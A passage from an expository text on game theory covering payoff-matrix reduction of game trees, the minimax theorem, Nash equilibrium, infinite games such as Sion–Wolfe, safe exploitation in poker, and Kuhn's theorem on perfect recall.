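The proof works with a table of numbers and does not involve cards, turns or what the players know. To apply it to a game tree, we have to turn the tree into such a table without changing what the players can achieve.

The proof requires a finite table. A finite tree always gives one, because it has finitely many information sets with finitely many moves at each, so each player has finitely many pure strategies. The table can be far too large to write down, but the proof requires only that it exist.

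Once each player has fixed a pure strategy, the ending depends only on the chance moves. Their probabilities are known, so each pair of pure strategies produces a lottery over endings, and the entry in the table is its expected payoff. If player 1 bets only with High and player 2 calls, player 1 wins 2 with High and loses 1 with Low, so the entry is $\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)=\tfrac12$. If player 2 folds instead, the entry is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)=0$. Replacing the lottery by its average changes nothing for players who compare lotteries by expected payoff.

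A strategy is a complete plan, so it includes the player's reaction to everything he or she could learn during the game. Player 1, for example, can decide what to do with Low before seeing the card. A strategy also reflects what the player will not learn, because it must name the same move for every position in an information set.

The players can therefore choose their strategies at the same time, each without knowing the other's choice, even if they take turns moving. This is true of both chess and poker. Two chess players could each write a complete plan and hand it to a referee, who would play out the game.

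Finally, the proof needs the expected payoff to be linear in each player's probabilities. The induction used this when player 2 mixed $q^*$ with $\bar q$ and each row earned the corresponding average. The double sum for $u(p,q)$ is linear in $p$ and in $q$ because they are probabilities of whole plans. The payoff can be nonlinear in the probabilities of single moves, because those of a player who moves twice are multiplied together. The minimax theorem for mixed strategies does not require perfect recall, although turning a mixed strategy into move-by-move play does.

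We can compare the two versions of the one-card game in a single table, with a column for each pure strategy player 2 has when the card is face up.

| Player 1's strategy | Calls both | Folds to both | Calls only High | Calls only Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always bet | 0 | 1 | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| bet only with High | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| bet only with Low | −3/2 | 0 | 0 | −3/2 |
| always fold | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

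The entry for "bet only with High" and "calls only Low" is 0, which is the smallest number in its row and the largest in its column. This is the value already found by backward induction. Turning the card face down removes the two right-hand columns and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. In the smaller table, no entry is both the smallest in its row and the largest in its column, so the players need to randomise, and the value rises to 1/3. The theorem applies to both tables because both are finite.

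### What von Neumann's definition covered

Von Neumann carried out this reduction in 1928 and considered games with hidden information from the start. His examples included roulette, chess, baccarat and bridge. In Kjeldsen's account of his definition, a game consists of a fixed number of events, each with finitely many possible outcomes. Chance decides some of them with known probabilities, and the players decide the others. For each event that a player decides, the rules must specify which player decides it and which earlier events that player knows about. The rules also assign the payoffs, which add up to zero.

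He then introduced strategies as complete plans, combined all chance events into one and replaced the payoffs with their expected values. This reduced the game to one in which each player picks a number without knowing what the others have picked. He did this for any number of players, and only then restricted himself to two. Chess is a special case in which the player to move knows all the earlier events. The minimax theorem therefore covered games with both open and hidden information from the start.

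His definition was narrower than the modern game tree with information sets, which comes from Kuhn's 1953 work. Von Neumann fixed the number and order of events in advance, along with who decides each event, how many outcomes it has and which earlier events that player knows. In Kuhn's model, all of this may depend on how the game has gone.

The one-card game fits von Neumann's definition with a small adjustment. The deal is the first event. Player 1, who knows the deal, then bets or folds, and player 2, who knows only player 1's choice, calls or folds. The definition fixes the number of events, so player 2 has to choose even after player 1 has folded, but the payoff is −1 either way. Player 2 therefore has four plans instead of two. They form two pairs with identical payoffs, so the matrix has two duplicate columns and the value of the game does not change.

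Other games are harder to describe with a fixed list of events. Suppose a coin decides which of two players gets the first chance to stop the game. The other player gets a chance only if the first declines, and neither learns how the coin fell. When player 1's turn comes, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 has already moved. No fixed list can place player 1's choice both before and after player 2's. In Kuhn's model, player 1's two possible positions form one information set.

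This game nevertheless has an ordinary payoff matrix. Each player has two pure strategies, to stop or to decline when asked, and each pair of strategies, one per player, determines a lottery over endings. The reduction to a matrix does not use the fixed order of events, so the same proof covers every finite two-player zero-sum game in Kuhn's model.

### Games with infinitely many strategies

The proof has three premises. The players' interests must be opposed, because both linear programs use the same matrix, with player 1's gain as player 2's loss. The players must be able to randomise independently and must care about expected payoffs. There must be finitely many pure strategies, because the induction removes rows and columns one by one until one payoff is left.

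Without the last premise the theorem can fail completely. Holzman's standard example is a game in which each player names a positive whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever probabilities player 1 chooses, player 2 can name a number so large that player 1 almost never reaches it, so player 1 cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot keep player 1's probability of winning below any level less than 1. The max-min is therefore 0 and the min-max is 1.

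A game can lack a value even when both players choose from a bounded interval, such as the numbers between 0 and 1. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published an example in 1957, and Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) analyse it in detail in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*. The game can be described as a contest over two battlefields. Each player divides an army of size 1 between them, and player 2 already has an extra force of size $\tfrac12$ on the second. Player 1 sends $x$ to the first battlefield, player 2 sends $y$, and both send the rest to the second. The larger force wins each battlefield. Player 1 earns 1 by winning either battlefield, 0 by drawing one and losing the other, and −1 by losing both. Player 1 thus earns 1 if $y<x$ or $y>x+\tfrac12$, −1 if $x<y<x+\tfrac12$, and 0 otherwise.

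Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by sending everything to the second battlefield with probability 1/3 and everything to the first with probability 2/3. No strategy guarantees more. Let $r$ be the probability that player 1 sends less than half the army to the first battlefield. If player 2 sends everything to the first, player 1 earns at most $r$, because player 1 can then win the second only by sending less than half to the first. If player 2 sends just under half to the first, player 1 earns about $1-2r$. The smaller of $r$ and $1-2r$ is never more than 1/3.

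Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/7 by choosing $y=\tfrac14$, $y=\tfrac12$ and $y=1$ with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. This too is the best possible. Suppose player 1 has three replies, $x=0$, $x=1$ and an $x$ just under a half, with weights 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. Their weighted average payoff is at least 3/7 against every $y$, except those in the small stretch from the third $x$ up to a half. Whatever probabilities player 2 uses, moving this $x$ closer to a half makes the probability of that stretch as small as desired, so at least one of the three replies earns 3/7 or falls short by a negligible amount.

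The max-min is therefore 1/3, the min-max is 3/7, and the game has no value. In a finite game, the weights 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7 would give player 1 a strategy that guarantees 3/7. They don't here, because how close the number "just under a half" must be to a half depends on player 2's probabilities. Once player 1 fixes that number, player 2 can choose one between it and a half.

The value of a finite version of such a game may reveal little about the infinite game. If both players may choose only from evenly spaced numbers, the game is finite and has a value by the minimax theorem. Aspect and Ewerhart found that this value is 2/5 when the interval has an even number of steps, at least four, and 3/7 when it has an odd number, at least five. With an odd number of steps, no two allowed numbers lie exactly a half apart, so draws on the second battlefield disappear. When they adjusted the payoffs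 to bring these draws back, they obtained 1/3, 2/5 or 1/2, depending on the adjustment. The last is higher than the min-max of the original game. Making the grid finer does not bring these values together.

The minimax theorem can hold even when players have infinitely many strategies. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, recall that Ville extended it in 1938 to zero-sum games on the interval from 0 to 1 whose payoffs change continuously with the players' choices. The Sion–Wolfe game falls outside this result because its payoff jumps from 1 to −1 as $y$ passes $x$. Khan and colleagues propose to keep such games and widen the notion of a mixed strategy, so that probabilities need to add up only over finitely many separate events and not over infinitely many. A player can then place probability immediately below 1/2 without placing it on any particular number.

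With such strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has a Nash equilibrium. But Aspect and Ewerhart point out that it is unclear who wins when both players choose a number just under a half, and that the expected payoff can depend on whose choice one averages over first. Khan and colleagues deal with this by using limits of ordinary strategies that use finitely many numbers. Under their method, however, a zero-sum game can have equilibria with different payoffs, so it need not have a single value.

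Whether the information is open also matters in the infinite case. Suppose player 2 sees $x$ before choosing $y$ in the Sion–Wolfe game. Player 2 can then answer any $x$ below 1 with a slightly larger number and win both battlefields, and can answer $x=1$ with $y=1$ for a draw on the first. Player 1 earns 0 by choosing $x=1$ and can do no better, so the open version has the value 0. Working back from the end gives a value for any open zero-sum game with bounded payoffs and a fixed number of moves, although a player may only be able to get arbitrarily close to it.

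## Nash equilibrium and why it coincides with maximin

A player can work out a maximin strategy without any opinion about what the opponent will do. Nash equilibrium is a condition on both players' strategies together. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two players' expected payoffs. A pair of strategies $(s^*,t^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_1(s^*,t^*)\ge u_1(s,t^*)\ \text{ for every } s\in S\quad\text{and}\quad u_2(s^*,t^*)\ge u_2(s^*,t)\ \text{ for every } t\in T.$$

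In a Nash equilibrium between two players, each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The definition extends to any number of players and any payoffs, whether or not the players' interests are opposed. Like the definition of a maximin strategy, it does not refer to information sets.

A mixed strategy earns the weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, so it is a best response only if every pure strategy in the mixture is also a best response. In the one-card betting game, player 1's maximin strategy is to always bet with High and to bet with Low one time in three, and player 2's is to call a bet two times in three. Against player 2's strategy, player 1 earns more by betting with High than by folding, and earns the same on average from betting and folding with Low. Against player 1's strategy, calling and folding after a bet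 lose player 2 the same amount on average. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Player 2's calling frequency of two in three matters only because of its effect on player 1's best strategy. If player 2 called more often, player 1 would do better to stop bluffing, and if player 2 called less often, player 1 would do better to bet every time.

### Nash's existence theorem

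John Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, whatever their number and payoffs. He assigned to each combination of strategies the set of all combinations of best responses to it. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some combination belongs to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, replaced this with a proof from an older result, Brouwer's theorem. It states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Nash's map adjusts every player's probabilities at once. Suppose a player uses pure strategy $a$ with probability $p_a$. Let $\varphi_a$ be the amount the player would gain by switching to $a$ entirely, or zero if the switch would not help. The new probability is

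$$p_a'=\frac{p_a+\varphi_a}{1+\sum_b \varphi_b}.$$

If player 1 always bets and player 2 always calls in the one-card game, player 1 earns 0 but would earn 1/2 by betting only with High. The map therefore moves a third of player 1's probability to "bet only with High".

At an equilibrium nobody can gain by switching, so every $\varphi_a$ is zero and the map changes nothing. For the converse, suppose the map changes nothing. The least profitable pure strategy that a player uses earns no more than the player's average payoff, so its $\varphi_a$ is zero and its new probability is $p_a$ divided by $1+\sum_b\varphi_b$. This equals $p_a$ only if the sum is zero, so no switch helps this player. The same is true of every player, so the combination is an equilibrium. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists, but not that applying the map repeatedly leads to one.

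The theorem requires finitely many pure strategies but makes no assumption about what each player can observe. Nash's worked example is a game of hidden information, a simplified three-player poker with only high and low cards. It has a single equilibrium, in which the first player, when holding a high card, opens the betting only 31% of the time. On average, the player who acts last wins what the other two lose.

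### Every equilibrium consists of maximin strategies

In a two-player zero-sum game we can write $u$ for player 1's payoff and $-u$ for player 2's. Let $(s^*,t^*)$ be an equilibrium. Player 1 cannot gain by changing, so

$$u(s^*,t^*)=\max_{s}u(s,t^*),$$

which is the ceiling of $t^*$. Player 2 cannot gain either. Player 2's payoff is $-u$, so this means that no reply to $s^*$ makes $u$ smaller:

$$u(s^*,t^*)=\min_{t}u(s^*,t),$$

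which is the guarantee of $s^*$. This is where the proof uses opposed interests, because the reply that is best for player 2 is also the one that hurts player 1 most.

The guarantee of $s^*$ thus equals the ceiling of $t^*$. Since no guarantee can exceed any ceiling, no strategy of player 1 guarantees more than $s^*$ and no strategy of player 2 has a lower ceiling than $t^*$, so both are maximin strategies. This argument proves the minimax theorem, without assuming it, for any game that has an equilibrium, and by Nash's theorem every finite game has one. Nash pointed out in 1950 that his theorem and the minimax theorem are equivalent in the zero-sum case.

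### Every pair of maximin strategies is an equilibrium

Now let $s^*$ and $t^*$ be maximin strategies. The guarantee of $s^*$ is the max-min and the ceiling of $t^*$ is the min-max, so

$$\max_s\min_t u(s,t)\;\le\;u(s^*,t^*)\;\le\;\min_t\max_s u(s,t).$$

By the minimax theorem, the maximin and minimax values are the same number $v$. Player 1's maximin strategy $s^*$ guarantees player 1 at least $v$, and player 2's minimax strategy $t^*$ limits player 1 to at most $v$, so $u(s^*,t^*)=v$. Player 1 cannot gain by switching strategies, because no strategy earns more than $v$ against $t^*$. Player 2 cannot gain by switching either, because in a zero-sum game player 2 gains only if player 1's payoff falls below $v$, and $s^*$ prevents that. The pair $(s^*,t^*)$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

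Without the minimax theorem, a pair of maximin strategies need not be an equilibrium. If the players of the one-card game may use only pure strategies, "always bet" and "bet only with High" are both maximin strategies for player 1, with a guarantee of 0, and calling is player 2's maximin strategy. Neither pair is an equilibrium, because the best responses in pure strategies form a cycle. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the problem remains even with mixed strategies. Both players have maximin strategies, but player 1 can guarantee only 1/3, while player 2 can hold the payoff only to 3/7, so the game has no equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies.

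Neither proof depends on what the players know. Schmid proves both directions for open games, then observes that the proofs apply unchanged to games with hidden information. The information sets determine the finite sets of pure strategies $S$ and $T$, and the minimax theorem holds for any such sets. The only difference with perfect information is that the max-min and min-max are already equal for pure strategies.

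### One value, and strategies that fit together

Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives player 1 the same payoff $v$. The equilibria are also interchangeable. If $(s,t)$ and $(s',t')$ are equilibria, all four strategies are maximin strategies, so $(s,t')$ and $(s',t)$ are equilibria too. The players therefore do not have to agree on an equilibrium beforehand, and we can call a strategy optimal without specifying the other player's strategy.

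Any mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal, because its payoff against every $t$ is an average of two payoffs that are both at least $v$. The optimal strategies therefore form a convex set, so a player has either one or infinitely many. Raghavan's handbook chapter *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* gives a theorem by Shapley and Snow that this set has finitely many corners, each of which comes from solving linear equations for some square part of the payoff matrix.

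In the one-card game, each player has only one optimal strategy when the card is hidden, but player 2 has infinitely many when it is face up. Player 2 must always fold against High, but may call against Low with any probability $c_L$ from 2/3 to 1. If player 1 always bets, player 1's average payoff is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12(1-3c_L)$, which is at most 0, the value of the face-up game, when $c_L \ge 2/3$.

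Mixing means drawing one of the two complete plans and following it throughout. Averaging the probabilities at each position can give a different result, as Schmid shows with an example. Suppose a player has to make a certain move twice in a row to reach some position. A strategy that makes the move with probability 0.8 each time reaches the position with probability 0.64, and one that makes it with probability 0.2 each time reaches it with probability 0.04. An even mixture of the two reaches the position with probability 0.34, but a strategy that makes the move with the average probability, 0.5, reaches it with probability only 0.25.

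A player who alternates between the two seats and plays optimally in each can't lose on average, because optimal play guarantees an expected payoff of at least $v$ in one seat and at least $-v$ in the other. The one-card game favours player 1 by 1/3 a hand, but it is even for two people who take turns in the two seats.

### When interests are not opposed

In the game of Chicken, two drivers arrive at a crossroads at the same time, and each has to stop or go. A driver who stops gets 0, one who goes alone gets 1, and if both go they crash and get −100 each. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff first.

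| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 goes** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

Stopping guarantees 0. Going with any positive probability $q$ lowers the guarantee to $-100q$, so stopping is the only maximin strategy for either driver. But when both stop, either could get 1 by going instead, so the pair of maximin strategies is not an equilibrium. Schmid lists three equilibria. In two of them, one driver stops and the other goes. In the third, each goes with probability 1/101, which makes going worth $\tfrac{100}{101}-\tfrac{100}{101}=0$, the same as stopping.

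The proof that equilibrium strategies are maximin strategies fails here at the step that uses opposed interests. When player 1 goes, player 2's best reply is to stop, while the reply that hurts player 1 most is to go. So player 1's equilibrium payoff of 1 is far above the −100 that going guarantees. The other consequences fail too. Player 1 earns 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other two, and if each driver picks the equilibrium in which that driver goes first, they crash.

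The minimax theorem still holds for player 1's payoffs taken alone, since player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by always going. But player 2 has no interest in limiting player 1's payoff for its own sake, because always going risks a crash.

Maximin strategies can fail to form an equilibrium even when no information is hidden. Suppose the second driver in Chicken sees what the first one does before choosing, which makes it a game of perfect information. By backward induction, player 2 does the opposite of whatever player 1 does, so player 1 goes and gets 1. Player 1's maximin strategy is still to stop, because player 2 could go anyway and take a large loss. Under every maximin strategy, player 2 stops after seeing player 1 go, so player 1 would gain by going instead of stopping. No pair of maximin strategies is therefore an equilibrium, just as in the simultaneous version. There is also an equilibrium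 in which player 2 plans to go whatever happens and player 1 therefore stops. Player 1 gets only 0 in that equilibrium, so even the open game has no single equilibrium payoff.

When players' interests are not opposed, their maximin strategies can form an equilibrium and still be a poor choice. In one of Nash's examples, two players each get 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. The maximin strategy for each is to choose at random with equal probabilities. These strategies form an equilibrium, but each player's expected payoff is −4.5. Both would be better off in either of the equilibria where their choices match.

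With three or more players, Nash equilibrium and maximin need not coincide even if the payoffs add up to zero. Schmid notes that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who has no moves and receives whatever balances the total. In Chicken, the dummy would receive 200 after a crash, and the drivers' choices and payoffs would not change.

### What an optimal strategy does not promise

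An optimal strategy guarantees the value of the game, but it may earn no more than that against a bad opponent. In the one-card game, player 1's optimal strategy earns 1/3 against an opponent who always folds, while always betting would earn 1. Against an opponent who always calls, betting only with High would earn 1/2.

In some games an optimal strategy does punish errors. If player 1 folds with High, an optimal player 2 gains 1 instead of losing 5/3 on average. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, call a strategy a mistake if some optimal strategy of the opponent earns more than the value against it, so neither always folding nor always calling is a mistake for player 2. A theorem in Raghavan's chapter shows that if a pure strategy gives up exactly the value against every optimal strategy of the opponent, then some optimal strategy uses it. The pure strategies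 that are not mistakes are therefore exactly those that appear in some optimal strategy.

Some optimal strategies profit more than others from an opponent's errors. Ferguson and Ferguson study a poker model of Borel's in which each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1. Both players stake 1, and player 1 then folds or bets a further amount, for example 2. With a bet of 2, player 2 should call with hands above 1/2, and player 1 should bet with all hands above 1/2 and bluff with half of the hands below it. Player 1's guarantee is the same whichever half is used, but the choice matters against an opponent who calls too often. If player 2 calls with a hand of 0.3, a bluff with 0.4 wins. Player 1 should therefore bluff with the hands between 1/4 and 1/2. Ferguson and Ferguson call this strategy admissible, meaning that no other strategy does better against one opponent without doing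 worse against another.

The same distinction exists with open cards. In the face-up game, player 2 can call against Low two times in three and still play optimally. If player 1 mistakenly bets with every card, this strategy breaks even, while always calling against Low wins 1/2 per hand.

### Whether to play the optimal strategy against a weak opponent

In 1956, Daniel Ellsberg objected to the advice to play maximin. He imagined a "reluctant duellist" who doubts that the opponent will follow the theory. Zappia (2015) recounts in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* that Ellsberg thought such a player had good reason not to follow it either. The one-card game partly supports him. If player 1 is certain that player 2 calls with some probability $c$, "always bet" earns $1-c$ and "bet only with High" earns $c/2$. The better of the two earns more than 1/3 unless $c = 2/3$, when both earn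 exactly 1/3.

But player 2's behaviour may depend on player 1's. If player 2 knows player 1's strategy and responds as well as possible, player 1 earns exactly that strategy's guarantee, and so should choose the strategy with the highest guarantee. The disagreement is about whether player 2 will notice player 1's strategy and adapt to it. A regular opponent has the chance to do so, but a stranger who plays a single hand does not.

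We can calculate how much confidence it takes to deviate. *Safe Equilibrium* describes a method called restricted Nash response, in which *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) has the opponent follow a fixed model with probability $p$ and otherwise make the best reply to the player's strategy. Suppose the model is "always folds" and player 1 bets with Low with probability $\ell$, where $\ell\ge 1/3$. The expected payoff is

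$$p\,\ell+(1-p)\,\frac{1-\ell}{2},$$

which rises with $\ell$ if $p$ is above 1/3 and falls if it is below. Player 1 should therefore bet every time if the model is right with probability more than 1/3, and should otherwise play the optimal strategy.

*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* points out the danger of mistaken models, and *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* adds the danger of opponents who deceive on purpose. Player 2 could fold for a while to tempt player 1 into always betting, then start to call. Compared with the optimal strategy, player 1 gains 2/3 per hand in the first phase and loses 1/3 per hand in the second. Player 2 therefore profits only if player 1 takes more than twice as long to notice the change as player 2 spent folding. In other games, the ratio can be much worse for player 1.

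A player can choose a strategy between the two extremes by limiting how much of the guarantee to risk. A strategy is $\varepsilon$-safe if its guarantee is at most $\varepsilon$ below the value. With $\varepsilon=1/12$, player 1 can bet with Low half the time, which lowers the guarantee from 1/3 to 1/4 but raises the payoff against someone who always folds from 1/3 to 1/2.

In repeated play, a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without giving up any of the guarantee. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain how in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured that this was impossible, but disproved their conjecture in 2015. Their methods keep a running total of the opponent's "gifts", meaning what the opponent has lost through strategies that are not best responses to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The player deviates only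 when this total covers the most that the deviation could lose. Always folding in the one-card game is not a gift, because it is a best response to player 1's only optimal strategy. Player 1 therefore never accumulates any gifts, and any attempt to exploit the folder puts part of the 1/3 at risk.

These methods need an exact equilibrium to start from. In large poker games, programs have only approximate ones, so Jeary and Turrini measure gifts and risks against the weaker guarantee that the program's actual strategy can achieve.

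Recent poker programs also learn to exploit opponents directly. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a neural network on the history of earlier hands and on play against a varied pool of weak opponents. The resulting program beat weak players, including kinds it had not met in training, and lost nothing against equilibrium opponents. Its result against equilibrium opponents is limited evidence of safety. In the one-card game, always betting guarantees only 0, yet it earns the full 1/3 against player 2's equilibrium strategy, because an equilibrium opponent does not punish a strategy that is not a mistake. Playing against a best response does measure safety. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses this test in games small enough to search completely, and computes the worst case of each candidate strategy before the program may play it.

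## Memory and the two ways of playing at random

The minimax theorem is about mixed strategies, in which a player draws a complete plan at random before the game. Few people play cards this way. They play a behaviour strategy, looking at their hand and then deciding how often to bluff. The theorem also applies to behaviour strategies if the players have perfect recall.

### Perfect recall

A player's record at a position is the list of the player's own information sets along the path from the start of the game to that position, in order, together with the move the player made at each. A player has perfect recall if, within each of that player's information sets, all positions have the same record. If two positions in one set had different records, a player who remembered the game so far could tell them apart. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with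 Unawareness*, quote Kuhn's explanation that the rules allow each player to remember everything they knew at their earlier moves and what they chose there.

Perfect recall concerns only what a player once knew, so Player 2 in the betting game has it despite never seeing the card. With perfect information, every information set contains a single position, so there are no records to compare and the condition holds automatically, which is why it needs no mention in discussions of chess. If the rules made chess players forget how the pieces had reached their squares, several positions would share an information set, and chess would be a game of hidden information.

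### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, and vice versa. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every ending the same probability, whatever the other players do.

The conversion from mixed to behaviour strategies is a conditional probability. Let $\sigma(s)$ be the probability of drawing the pure strategy $s$. For an information set $I$, let $S(I)$ be the pure strategies that make every move in the player's record at $I$. The player then chooses move $a$ at $I$ with probability

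$$b(a\mid I)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S(I),\;s(I)=a}\sigma(s)}{\sum_{s\in S(I)}\sigma(s)}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the player's own moves never lead to $I$, and any probabilities will do there. The formula makes sense only with perfect recall, since otherwise different positions in $I$ would have different sets $S(I)$.

To see that it works, we can follow the player's moves $a_1,a_2,\dots$ at information sets $I_1,I_2,\dots$ on the way to some ending. The record at $I_2$ is the record at $I_1$ plus the move $a_1$, so the numerator at $I_1$ is the denominator at $I_2$, and the same holds at each later step. When we multiply the fractions, everything cancels except the last numerator, which is the total probability of the plans that make all of these moves. This is the player's contribution to the probability of the ending under the mixed strategy. Chance and the other players contribute the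 same amount in both cases.

In Schmid's example, a player must make a certain move twice in a row to succeed. An even mixture of two strategies, which make the move with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 each time, succeeds with probability 0.34. The formula gives a probability of 0.5 for the first move and 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 for the second, because a player who has already made the move once is probably following the 0.8 strategy. The product of these two probabilities is also 0.34.

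A behavior strategy becomes an equivalent mixed strategy when each pure strategy is assigned the product of the probabilities of its moves. Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, credits this result to Dalkey. It does not require perfect recall, only that no path passes through the same information set twice.

Every player with perfect recall in a finite two-player zero-sum game therefore has an optimal behaviour strategy. The minimax theorem shows that an optimal mixed strategy exists, and the formula turns it into probabilities for single moves without changing the expected payoff it guarantees. Nash's existence theorem gives every finite game an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the same conversion gives every finite game with perfect recall an equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

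### The converse

Kuhn also proved the converse, that if every mixed strategy of every player has an equivalent behaviour strategy, then the game has perfect recall. Thompson had already proved this in a RAND Corporation memorandum of January 1952, using Kuhn's definition. Foo and Schipper note that well-known textbooks prove only that perfect recall guarantees equivalent behaviour strategies, as do Kuhn's lecture notes from 2002.

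In Thompson's argument, a player without perfect recall has some information set containing two positions $x$ and $y$ such that the way to $x$ includes one of the player's own moves that the way to $y$ does not. Suppose the player tosses a coin to choose between two plans. One plan is to head for $x$ and choose $a$ there. The other is to avoid $x$, head for $y$ and choose a different move $b$ there. Under this mixture the player never chooses $b$ at $x$. A behaviour strategy that sometimes produces "$x$, then $a$" and sometimes "$y$, then $b$" must reach $x$ with positive probability and choose $b$ in that information set with positive probability, so it sometimes chooses $b$ at $x$ and is not equivalent to the mixture. Thompson assumes that the player always has at least two moves, since otherwise the second plan might have no way to avoid $x$.

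The converse compares strategies, but a forgetful player may earn just as much without having a behaviour strategy to match every mixed one. For example, someone who picks two bits in a one-player game, forgetting the first before picking the second, can still reach any of the four results with a pure strategy, so they lose nothing by forgetting. Thompson called a game solvable by behaviour strategies if, whatever the payoffs, every group of players can guarantee as much with behaviour strategies as with mixed ones. He proved that these are exactly the games equivalent, in terms of such guarantees, to some game with perfect recall.

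Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to games in which a player may be unaware that some moves exist and learn of them during play. In these games, perfect recall also requires that players never lose awareness of a move. Perfect recall still implies that each mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, provided that players do not invent false pasts to explain how they got where they are. The converse fails unless each player's awareness stays constant along every path of play.

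### Three matching bits

Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, gives a game that shows what can go wrong when a player forgets an earlier move. An opponent secretly picks a bit, 0 or 1. The player then picks a bit twice, without remembering the first pick when making the second. If all three bits match, the player wins 1 from the opponent. Otherwise neither wins anything.

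Suppose the player randomises independently, choosing 1 with probability $x$ at the first pick and $y$ at the second. The player earns $xy$ if the opponent's bit is 1 and $(1-x)(1-y)$ if it is 0, and the guarantee is the smaller of these two payoffs. The product of the payoffs is $x(1-x)\cdot y(1-y)$, which is at most $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$, so the smaller one is at most $\tfrac14$. Choosing $x=y=\tfrac12$ achieves this, so the max-min is $\tfrac14$.

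Now let the opponent choose 1 with probability $z$. The player can earn $z$ by picking 1 twice or $1-z$ by picking 0 twice, so the opponent cannot hold the player below 1/2. If $z=\tfrac12$, the player earns half the probability that the two picks agree, which is at most 1/2. The min-max is therefore 1/2.

In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, player 1's guarantee equals player 2's ceiling. Here no guarantee exceeds 1/4 and no ceiling is below 1/2, so the game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. If player 2 is more likely to choose one bit, player 1 will pick that bit twice, and player 2 will then switch to the other. If player 2 chooses each bit with probability 1/2, player 1's best responses are to pick 1 twice or to pick 0 twice, and player 2 will then gain by choosing the opposite bit.

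The minimax theorem fails here because the payoff contains the product $xy$, so it is not linear in the player's probabilities. The payoff also fails the weaker condition in von Neumann's 1928 proof, that if two strategies both earn at least some amount against a given opponent, every average of them does too. Against $z=\tfrac12$, picking 1 twice and picking 0 twice both earn 1/2, but their average, $x=y=\tfrac12$, earns 1/4.

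With a mixed strategy, the player tosses one coin before play to decide whether to pick 1 twice or 0 twice. This earns 1/2 whatever the opponent does, and the max-min and the min-max are both 1/2, as the minimax theorem requires. A player who remembers the first pick can get the same result move by move, by picking the first bit at random and then repeating it.

Researchers disagree about whether a forgetful player may use a mixed strategy. To follow one plan through both picks, the player must still remember the result of the coin toss when making the second. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) excludes mixed strategies because they amount to a form of memory. Under this rule Nash's existence theorem no longer holds, as Wichardt (2008) had shown with a counterexample in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*. Tewolde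 and colleagues turn his game into a penalty kick. The shooter chooses a side before the whistle, forgets the choice, chooses again just before kicking, and can score only if the two choices match. If mixed strategies are allowed, choosing left twice or right twice with equal probability is an equilibrium strategy for the shooter.

Forgetting can also make behaviour strategies stronger than mixed ones. Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013), in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, show that some behaviour strategies have no equivalent mixed strategy. This happens with absentmindedness, when a single play can pass through the same information set twice, so that the player does not know which of the two turns it is. In a one-player example by Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, the player has two such turns and wins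 1 only by choosing one move first and the other move second. A pure strategy names the same move for both turns, so neither a pure strategy nor a mixture of them ever wins. A player who tosses a fair coin at each turn wins with probability 1/4. The payoff matrix of such a game is still finite and has a value, but that value can be lower than what an absentminded player can earn by randomising at each turn.

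### Partners who cannot confer

These problems can arise even when nobody forgets anything. Farina describes the matching bits example with two partners, each of whom turns one penny without seeing the other's. Each partner remembers everything, but if we treat the team as one player, that player does not know at the second pick what happened at the first.

Bridge has the same structure. Gimbert and colleagues describe it as a game between two teams, North and South against East and West, whose members have the same payoffs but may not talk freely. Treated as a single player, the North–South team knows North's cards when North moves but no longer knows them when South moves. Thompson gave two reasons for studying behaviour strategies, one of which was that the members of such a team may be unable to agree on a plan before play or to communicate enough during it.

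The payoff partners can guarantee depends on when they may communicate. If they can talk privately throughout the game, Farina notes, they are in effect one player with perfect recall. If they can only agree on tactics beforehand, as in bridge or when two poker players collude, they can use mixed strategies. Farina imagines them writing several joint plans, sealing each in an envelope and choosing one at random just before play. They can also make the draw without meeting, by each feeding the time on a shared clock into the same random number generator. The minimax theorem holds in this case. If the partners cannot coordinate at all, each must randomise independently, and the theorem can fail.

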